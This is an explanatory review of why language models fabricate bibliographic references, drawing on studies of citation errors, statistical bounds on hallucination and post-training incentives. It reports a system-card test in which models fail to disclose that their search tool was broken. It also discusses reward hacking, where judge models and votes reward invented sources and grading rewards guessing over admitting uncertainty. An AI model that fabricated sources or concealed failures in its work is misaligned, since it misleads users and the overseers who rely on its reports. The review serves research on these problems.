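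They conclude that the improvement comes from separating the search from the revision. But the comparison is unfair to the one-step version, in which the model had to find the paper's identifier itself. In the two-step version, the software took the web address or DOI from the benchmark's own records, which the model had never seen. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so clibib's records were more likely to match it. The remedy surely helps, but users should expect a smaller gain because they often don't have the identifier. Those who do can fetch the record without a model.

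### Which generation the numbers describe

None of these studies includes a model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series. The most recent models they tested are from late 2025 and early 2026, and the audit left out the largest models. Current assistants may do much better, especially with search, but that is a guess until someone measures how often they invent references.

Developers' own reports measure related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test covers mistakes of every kind, and OpenAI warns that rates on such difficult cases do not reflect ordinary use. Another test in the report is more relevant to references. The model is given a task that would normally need a search,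 but the search tool is broken, and OpenAI counts how often the final answer does not disclose this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. Disclosure at least gives readers a reason to check the references.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists no evaluation of the references the model gives. It does report results on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 answered more of these questions than Mythos 5 did, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. If the same pattern holds for references, Mythos 5.1 would supply more real works and more invented ones than Mythos 5.

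## Why does learning to predict text produce references that do not exist?

Pre-training data contains the layout of a reference millions of times, but a particular title may appear next to its authors only once, or never. The model therefore learns the layout much better than it learns which details belong together. When it hasn't learned a detail, it fills in a likely one.

### One reference, field by field

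In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model produced a reference to an article that does not exist. The table lists the reference's fields in the order the model produced them, next to the real works that resemble them.

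| Field | GPT-4.1's output | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 marketing article with Vijay Mahajan |
| Year | 2010 | None |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
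| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Nobody traced the model's computation, but the output suggests how it arrived at the names. RFM analysis is a marketing method, so surnames from that field were likely tokens at the start of the reference. Once "Chitturi" was in the text, "Raghunathan" became far more likely, because the two have published together. The model got both of their initials wrong.

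By the time it reached the title, the model had listed four people who had probably never written a paper together, so no title could make the citation correct, and the software does not revise earlier tokens. The title matches a real one up to "Using", then replaces "iso-value curves" with a much more common phrase. The later fields are consistent with the earlier ones. Volume 9 of the journal came out in 2008, so volume 12 is about right for 2010, and the first issue of a volume normally starts on page 1.

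In symbols, the probability of a whole reference is a product:

P(authors) × P(year, given the authors) × P(title, given the authors and year) × …

Each factor can be reasonably high even if nobody ever published the combination. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, for example, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained a very simple model on film records with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The model chooses each field based only on the one before, so every neighbouring pair in its output comes from a real record, but the whole record can be false. A modern language model uses all the earlier fields, which helps only if it has learned how they go together.

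### The bound from facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) argues that a model that predicts text well must invent some facts, even if its training text contains no errors. The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains ten citations: five of paper A, three of paper B, one of C and one of D. The estimated chance that the next citation from the same literature will be of a paper other than these four is the share of citations whose paper appears exactly once, here two out of ten, or 20%.

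A model that predicts this literature well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to references absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the real ones from other plausible combinations of authors, title and journal. If there are 100 other real papers and a million plausible combinations, nearly all of the 20% goes to references that do not exist. A model that generates references with these probabilities will invent about one in five.

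This requires the model to be *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave its most likely responses too much probability as a group, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model to do so.

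Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **N** is the number of training examples, each a question with a response.
- **s** is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
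- **E** is the number of plausible wrong answers, for the question that has fewest.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It concerns the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the plausible ones and independently of all other questions, so no pattern helps predict it. It also assumes that the training data contains only correct answers and "I don't know", that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training examples are drawn independently, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training.

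Suppose the questions are paper titles and the answers are their authors. The training text gives a title with its authors 100 million times, and 20 million titles occur just once, so s is 20%. If each title has 100,000 plausible but wrong author lists, 2/E is negligible. The third term is about 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18.5% of answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this, and in the example the best one would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time. For the literature of ten citations, the third term is about 15, or 1,500%, so the theorem sets no useful lower limit on the error rate.

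The errors in the example concern titles that never occur in the training text, and s estimates how often users will ask about such titles. They need not concern the 20 million titles that occur once, because a model could memorise all of those.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a calibrated model that produced whole references at once would make the same errors as one that produced them token by token, because any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. The layout of a reference is also a recurring regularity.

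Miao and Kearns tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. As the share of film records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in a simple model's output rose from about 0% to 50%. The gap between the two shares is consistent with the theory because the model also became less calibrated. They also trained small language models on made-up biographies, and these models produced false statements less often when fewer of the biographies appeared only once.

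Deliberately worsening one model's calibration, by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, cut its rate of invention by about 40%. But late repetition increased the rate in two other models, both versions of GPT-2, so the experiments support the mechanism better than they support repetition as a remedy.

### How real bibliographies differ

Kalai and Vempala did not think their bound explained invented references. Authors, universities and indexes all advertise new papers, so even a paper that nobody cites should appear several times in a large training text. They concluded that inventing titles is not statistically necessary, and suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model has to fit many other kinds of information into the same weights.

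Their assumption about repetition looks too optimistic for obscure papers. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) collected 1.92 million papers and found that the median paper had seven citations and that 36.9% had two or fewer. They searched two open collections of training text for about 6,000 of the papers, using their titles and first authors. Papers with up to four citations averaged close to zero hits. The search missed any title with different punctuation or capitals, so the true numbers are higher, but many of these papers are probably rare in or absent from training data.

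Even so, s may be low, because it counts mentions rather than papers. In the ten-citation example, half of the papers appear only once, but they account for just 20% of the citations. A user who asked about papers in proportion to their fame would seldom ask about the obscure ones. Someone who wants ten references on a narrow topic will soon need obscure papers, and then the model can do much worse than the bound suggests.

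Other differences make errors easier to avoid. People write about the same subjects for years with the same colleagues, so authors are not matched to titles at random. A request for papers on a topic also has many correct answers, so a model could avoid errors by listing only the works it recalls well.

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, distinguishes whether a calibrated model must invent anything from how often it does. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound makes weaker assumptions about unseen facts, and its error term grows with the number of training documents. With enough training text, this version no longer guarantees that the model will invent anything.

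### Famous papers and large models

If repetition matters, models should do better on papers that people cite often. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight disciplines and asked for the authors. The error rate was the share of all names, true or generated, that appeared in only one of the two lists. For papers with at most two citations, it was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for its field, age, number of authors and title length.

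Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Niimi then compared the generated entries with the true ones by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For 81 references to existing papers, the similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). Niimi (2025) analysed the same references further in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* and estimated that reliable recall starts at around 90 citations. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the references nearly word for word.

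Niimi also split all 100 references in half by citation count. On a scale from 0 to 2, the more cited half scored 1.25 and the less cited half scored 0.73. This comparison is partly circular because invented papers have no citations, so all 17 of them presumably fell into the less cited half. Without them, that half would score about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

The threshold of 1,000 citations is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The similarity score is lenient, and an entry with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers still scored 0.80 out of 1. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, venue and pages for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. It also added a made-up subtitle, "A Review and New Perspectives", to an article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with over 19,000 citations, perhaps because Goodfellow is first author of two famous papers with almost the same title and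 several surveys have similar titles. Zhong and colleagues found many errors for papers with thousands of citations, probably because their models could not select papers that they could reproduce well.

Fame is not the only factor. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, whose sizes range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

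quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. For a topic with 1,000 publications, it predicts a quality of 0.08 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.51 for one with 405 billion. With a million publications, the predictions are 0.25 and 0.81.

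The effect of model size supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion about capacity. Larger models do better than smaller ones in the same family. They can't recall facts that their training text never contained, so the smaller models were probably failing on facts that their own training text did contain. The additional papers that the larger models recalled were also less famous. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

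The smallest models reused stock elements in their references. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications.

### Which details go wrong

For *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine models with publicly available weights. They asked the models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, and checked the fields separately. The table shows the percentage that were correct for three of the models.

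| Model | References requested | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15 | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 5 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 15 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 5 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 6.8 |
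| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 15 | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |

Every model was least accurate on authors. When Qwen2.5-32B was asked for 15 references, it got 40.2% of the titles right but only 13.1% of the author lists, so even with a correct title it named the right authors at most a third of the time. The gap also appears in medicine. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often.

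One reason is that an author list contains several facts, while a title is only one. In Niimi's study, titles and first authors became reliable at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Texts that mention a paper often give its title and first author, but seldom the full author list. Zhong and colleagues found that, in answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth in 70.5%.

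Models also make errors by following the usual format of a reference. For papers with a single author, the models in that study gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. A list of several authors is more typical than a single name, and the models seem to have reproduced the typical length.

Niimi found no connection between a paper's fame and whether the model got its year right, and suggests that the model estimates the year from when the topic was popular. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the year from its prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four of the faulty entries that Niimi sets beside the correct ones are dated 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

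Oddly, the table also shows that Qwen2.5-32B got more DOIs right than titles. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it memorised an unusual number of identifiers. But their program looked up the DOI first. If it accepted any DOI that led to a real publication, it would have counted an invented reference's DOI as correct even when that DOI belonged to another paper.

Citation style made no measurable difference. That fits the idea that models learn the format separately from the facts, but it is weak evidence for it. Chen and colleagues required the same five fields in a fixed structure for every style, so the models never had to write references that looked very different.

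A reference's position in the list mattered more. The first two references were the most accurate, then accuracy fell sharply and stayed flat from the third onwards. Chen and colleagues infer that models produce the references they have memorized most reliably first. The pattern could also explain why Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, since two accurate entries barely affect the average of a long list.

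### Why the model answers at all

Comparing the two versions of Qwen3-30B in the table helps show where the errors come from. The base version has had only pre-training, while the instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions. With 15 references, they differ by at most three percentage points in every field. With five, the gap reaches about six points, sometimes favoring the base version and sometimes the instruct version. In this pair, at least, the errors were there before post-training, which did little to remove them. But both versions had to fill in every field, so the comparison can't show whether post-training makes a model more or less likely to leave one blank.

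A model that cannot recall a paper's authors may still have learned something about them. Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice version of their test, where the options were the true author list and three others from the same field. For papers with at most two citations, where it could recall almost nothing, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. They conclude that most failures happen because the model cannot retrieve what it has learned, though some of the score may come from matching names to specialities.

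They therefore tried harder versions. Scores hardly changed when each false list differed from the true one by a single name, but that version may be easier than it looks. If the changed names are in different places, the true list is the one that has most in common with the others. Scores fell but stayed far above chance when a real collaborator of the first author replaced one of the true authors. So the models probably store more than they can recall, but 79% may overstate how much.

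Models make the most errors when citing rare and recent works because those works appear least in the training text. This does not explain why a model answers when it could decline. Zhong and colleagues gave models no way to decline, so the error rates they found may be higher than those of an assistant that can. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, and most of its entries still contained errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know", and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

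Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid inventing answers, despite the bound, by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated, but an assistant doesn't have to be. They argue that guessing persists after pre-training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

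## Does further training reward the appearance of evidence?

Pre-training explains how a model that starts a reference can end up writing a false one. The rewards that developers give in post-training have more influence on whether the model starts a reference at all or admits that it has no source. These rewards may go to answers that merely look well sourced.

The argument is that when people or judge models compare two answers, they prefer the one that appears to have sources, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. The raters seldom look the sources up, so an invented source raises an answer's rating as much as a real one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about reasoning: if a grader rewards whatever looks logical, a confident fake explanation scores higher than an admission of uncertainty. *Reward hacking* means getting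 a higher score without doing better at the task that the score is supposed to measure. Wen and colleagues had already raised the worry about human graders in the title of a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements of its answers.

### What people vote for

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where two anonymous models answered a user's question with the help of web search and the user could vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025 they collected about 12,650 votes. To find out what the winning answers had in common, they used a standard formula for contests between pairs:

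P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + β × d)

Here a and b are the overall strengths of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature, on a common scale, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for reference quality. The coefficient β measures how closely the votes follow the feature. It was 0.209 for the number of citations, so if two models are equally strong, the answer that is one unit ahead on citations wins about 55% of the time instead of 50%. Length mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.334.

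Miroyan and colleagues then checked the citations in about 800 conversations, using a language model to split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Either kind raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect, perhaps because there were too few to measure one.

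The irrelevant citations are unsupported citations, since the models had found the pages by searching, so the result is not direct evidence about references to works that do not exist. It is also a correlation. Long answers tend to contain more citations of both kinds, so unless the analysis fully separates answer length from number of citations, a preference for long answers could produce two similar coefficients even if voters ignored the citations. The votes are also noisy. Excluding ties, three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

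A vote doesn't record whether the voter opened a link, so the claim that raters seldom check is a guess. The near-equal coefficients are consistent with it, but some of the irrelevant citations would have fooled even a careful reader, because the claim differed only subtly from the content of the page. Voters may have noticed which sites the links led to. After allowing for the number of citations, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better.

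### Why researchers voted differently

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that more citations made an answer less popular. They analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level training. Voters in both had access to the cited sources. The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer was one standard deviation further ahead of its rival.

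| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Total number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Part of the disagreement with Search Arena comes from what the two studies counted. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that goes to each source. An answer that cites four papers equally often scores 2 whether it cites each one once or three times, although total citations rise from four to twelve. The negative figures for total citations therefore mostly reflect a dislike of answers that keep citing the same works.

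Miroyan and colleagues did not measure diversity separately, so their coefficient combines the effects of new sources and repeated ones. Adding the two effects in the table gives a rough equivalent. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both diversity and total citations would be about 1.7 points less likely to win in SciArena, but 5.2 points more likely to win in ResearchQA. On this combined measure, only the SciArena result still conflicts with the Search Arena result.

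SciArena also gave both models the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations was not based on more research. In Search Arena the models ran their own searches, so a long list of sources may have reflected a more thorough search. When Miroyan and colleagues compared two settings of the same product, the one that used more search results won 63.9% of its contests and the other won 57.6%.

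The voters also differed. A researcher voting on a question in a familiar field may recognise the cited papers, or notice that they don't fit, without opening them. Hou and colleagues don't assume their voters checked carefully, and warn that even experts may judge citations by rules of thumb.

Perhaps the most useful result in ResearchQA for studying invented references concerns mismatches, where a number in the text has no entry in the reference list or an entry in the list has no matching number in the text. Anyone can see this fault on the page, and voters penalized it heavily. An invented reference in a tidy list has no such visible fault. Training on votes like these would teach a model to keep its list consistent, which helps, but every reference in a consistent list could still be invented.

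### Judge models and invented authority

Human votes are expensive, so developers often use judge models instead. A judge model usually cannot look anything up, so it cannot check references against their sources. It can still recognise a suspicious reference from memory, and several experiments have tested whether this is enough.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asked six judge models to choose between two answers, then added an invented citation to one answer and asked again. ChatGPT gave the same verdict in 66.2% of cases, compared with 90.6% when it judged the unchanged answers twice. For GPT-4o, the figures were 78.7% and 92.5%. For GPT-4-Turbo, they were nearly equal, at 84.6% and 85.6%. Invented books and quotations affected the verdicts more than invented web addresses did.

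These percentages count every change of verdict, including changes against the answer with the citation, so they do not show how often the citation helped. But in the case studies, the judge models' explanations included citations as a reason for preferring an answer. There were only 150 test pairs, so a small gap, such as the one between Claude 3.5's 86.5% and 91.5%, could be due to chance.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a later test with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with known answers that people often get wrong. They had a language model add invented studies and scholarly wording to the false answer and reword the true one casually. For example, when the question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, the true answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the false answer cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov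 et al." for the claim that the phone dies. The table shows how often three judge models chose the true answer.

| Judge model | False answer cites invented studies | Same, judge warned beforehand | Same, judge reviews its verdict | False answer only sounds certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

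Gemma did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues give no results for the unaltered answers, so the first column alone can't show how much the invented studies lowered accuracy. The last column comes from another test with questions from the same benchmark, in which the false answers sounded certain and the true ones hesitant, but nobody added any sources. The judges were right more than 90% of the time in that test. They could evidently identify most of the true answers, so the false sources probably misled them.

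The test does not separate the effect of invented references from that of stock academic phrases. The instructions for rewriting the false answers asked for one or two fake citations and for jargon such as "empirically validated" and "peer-reviewed consensus", so either could have impressed the judges.

The most effective fix was to warn the judges beforehand that citations do not make an answer correct. This warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, while asking Claude to review its own verdicts for bias corrected only 28. When the review failed, Claude typically recognised that the study was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in its verdict for the false answer, because that answer was relevant to the question.

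Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair of the ResearchQA answers, leaving the text alone. Four open judge models then chose the altered answer less often. Wrong years and scrambled titles reduced how often they chose it by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between references reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the judges.

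So judge models do react to damage in a reference list, but it is unclear what they respond to. Wrong years in the past lowered scores more than years in the future, although a paper from the future is plainly impossible. Perhaps the random past years made the sources look out of date. None of the four alterations tests how a judge reacts to a typical fabricated reference, which usually has a fluent title and a sensible year.

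### When references cost points

In one experiment, adding references to a model's answers lowered its score. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. When they added a list of genuine, checked references on the general subject to the end of every answer, the model's score fell by 49%. In a second, subtler version, they placed five to seven references throughout each answer, chosen to fit what GPT-4 had said in reply to the same question, and the score fell by 48%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary.

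Judge models may still be susceptible to false authority despite this result. The benchmark contains many requests for help with programming, mathematics and business, where formal references look out of place, and the judge is instructed to value concise answers. Yin and colleagues asked which of two factual claims was correct, a question to which a named study appears relevant. Feuer and colleagues also tested only one judge model in this way. Together, the experiments suggest that judges reward a source when it seems to support the point at issue and penalise it when it looks like padding. Training a model on such judgements would therefore reward selective, plausible citation, but not adding references everywhere.

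The same paper also gives reason to doubt how well GPT-4o-mini checks accuracy. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

### Does training follow the judge?

The middle step of the argument is that models come to produce whatever the raters prefer. Preference training is meant to do this, so it would be surprising if it failed completely. The question here is whether training can raise a model's ratings without making its answers more accurate.

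Feuer and colleagues tested this on three small models that already followed instructions. They trained each one further by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one. The judge's scores rose from 4.3 to 12.4, from 18.0 to 40.8 and from 9.2 to 13.8. All three models' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points on tests of world knowledge with fixed correct answers.

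The loss of knowledge is small, and safety scores rose in all three cases and instruction-following scores in two. But the experiment shows that a judge's approval can rise greatly without any gain in knowledge. Feuer and colleagues did not count references in the answers before and after training, so the rise in approval could have come entirely from tone, length and layout.

Preference training can also make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that it reduced some kinds of false statement, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A well-informed rater can spot those errors without looking anything up. An invented article in a real journal is harder to spot, so it is doubtful that the improvement carries over to references.

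### No credit for "I don't know"

Tests that mark answers right or wrong create a different pressure, which exists even when the grader has the correct answer and never makes a mistake.

Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

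A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

on average, so the model does better to decline. With this penalty, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. In general, if a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for an error has to be t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. They want test instructions to state the threshold openly, so that one model can adapt to a strict test and a lenient one.

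Suppose a user wants ten papers and the model can recall six with certainty. For the other four, each of its guesses has a 30% chance of being real. A grader that only counts correct references gives the short list 6 points and the full list 7.2 on average. If the grader also subtracts 3 points for each false reference, the full list averages −1.2, and the model should stop at six.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing. But a benchmark shapes a model only if developers train on similar scores or use the results to choose between versions of the model. The ten benchmarks also cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and science questions, and don't test whether a model can produce a bibliography. Applying the argument to references therefore assumes that a habit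 of guessing learned on exam questions spreads to other requests, which is plausible but not covered by the proof.

### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding a correct final answer. This training makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. For example, if a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself and names the right mountain, the training also reinforces the sentence about Arizona.

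Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured whether models memorize such statements. They trained six open models on two sets of questions, one about general knowledge and one about articles and short books. Another language model picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as an option, and gave it to versions of the model saved before and after it was rewarded.

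After the models were rewarded for a falsehood, they chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. They chose unrewarded falsehoods, which they had stated in response to questions outside the training set, only 0.17 points more often. The difference appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions.

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to how well a model remembered it. Models remembered false statements best from hard questions, where few attempts ended in the right answer. This is probably because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and weights each one. In the usual version, the weight is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is correct, its weight is about 2.6, but if seven in eight are correct, each correct one gets about 0.4. A rare success on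 a hard question therefore has a much greater effect on the model, and so do any false statements in it.

The models also became less likely to decline. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. Further training did not make the models forget. A common safeguard against a model drifting too far from its starting point reduced the effect on recall by only about half a point on the one set of questions where the researchers tried it.

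Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the 4.83 points do not predict how often a model will repeat it in conversation. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore measured the probability that the models gave to the false statements themselves, and that probability also rose sharply after the reward.

They did not study references, but a model that tries two or three author lists for a half-remembered paper and then answers the question correctly would be in the same position as the model with Arizona in its reasoning. If the effect also occurs with references, training could strengthen particular invented details as well as a general habit of guessing.

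### From preferences to invented references

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and count the fabricated references and stock phrases each copy writes. One reward might favour answers that look well sourced, another might check every reference against a database, and a third might give credit for leaving a reference out. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of post-training and citation cues, addresses the link between reward and fabrication. The other experiments above each test one part of the argument, but none changes the reward and then counts references or stock phrases, so on their evidence the link is an inference.

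These findings can be combined only imperfectly because they cover different cases. The best evidence that judge models reward invented sources concerns short factual claims, where a named study seems to prove the claim. The evidence that training raises a judge's score without adding knowledge comes from small models and a benchmark on which adding references lowered the score. Human voters in Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations of real pages. No one has shown from these votes that they would reward an invented paper equally, though they seem unlikely to notice one without looking it up.

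Post-training may also have little effect on the details within a reference, since the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B differed little in this respect. Rewards are more likely to affect how often a model offers an unrequested reference or writes "research shows" when it has no reference to give.

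## Do models overuse phrases such as "studies show"?

Nobody has shown that they do. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of generated references, but direct counts of "studies show", "research suggests" and "experts say" are scarce. Demonstrating overuse would require counting these phrases in model text and in human writing of the same kind, leaving out cases where the text goes on to name the source. No published comparison seems to do this. Several studies have found that model text appeals to outside authority more often than human text does, but they counted much broader categories than these phrases. The only figures for individual verbs suggest that models, if anything, use them less often than people do.

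### The nearest things to a direct count

Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. They searched both sets for 140 words and phrases that can express a writer's stance, and checked by hand that each match did.

The counts for each marker set an upper limit on the number of stock phrases. Among the verbs that commonly follow "studies" or "research", GPT-4 used "suggest" 9 times, "show" and "demonstrate" 6 times each, "indicate" 3 times and "found" once. Even if "studies" or "research" was the subject every time, that is only 25 stock phrases in about 73,000 words, or one for every six essays. The students used "show" 29 times, "suggest" 8 times and "find" 8 times in about 78,000 words, so their upper limit is higher. One student wrote that "recent studies have shown"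 how sensibly people behave about the lottery, but named no study in that sentence.

The ceiling covers only verbs on the list, so it misses "according to research" and "experts agree". "Argue" occurred 50 times in GPT-4's essays and 44 times in the students'. The counts don't separate "critics argue", which has an unnamed source, from "I would argue", which has none. But GPT-4 used "I" only once in all its essays, compared with 243 times for the students, so many of its 50 uses of "argue" probably attribute claims to unnamed critics and supporters.

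*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, has a more direct measure. It codes each response for "broad attribution", meaning language such as "research suggests" that invokes research, experts or reports, whether or not the response identifies a source. The coding is yes or no, so one such phrase counts the same as ten, and long responses are more likely to contain one. A separate check flags wording that resembles a citation but comes without a link or a source saved by the platform. That check would also flag a complete reference without a web address, so neither measure isolates the stock phrase. A high rate would amount to overuse only if people used such phrases less often when answering similar questions.

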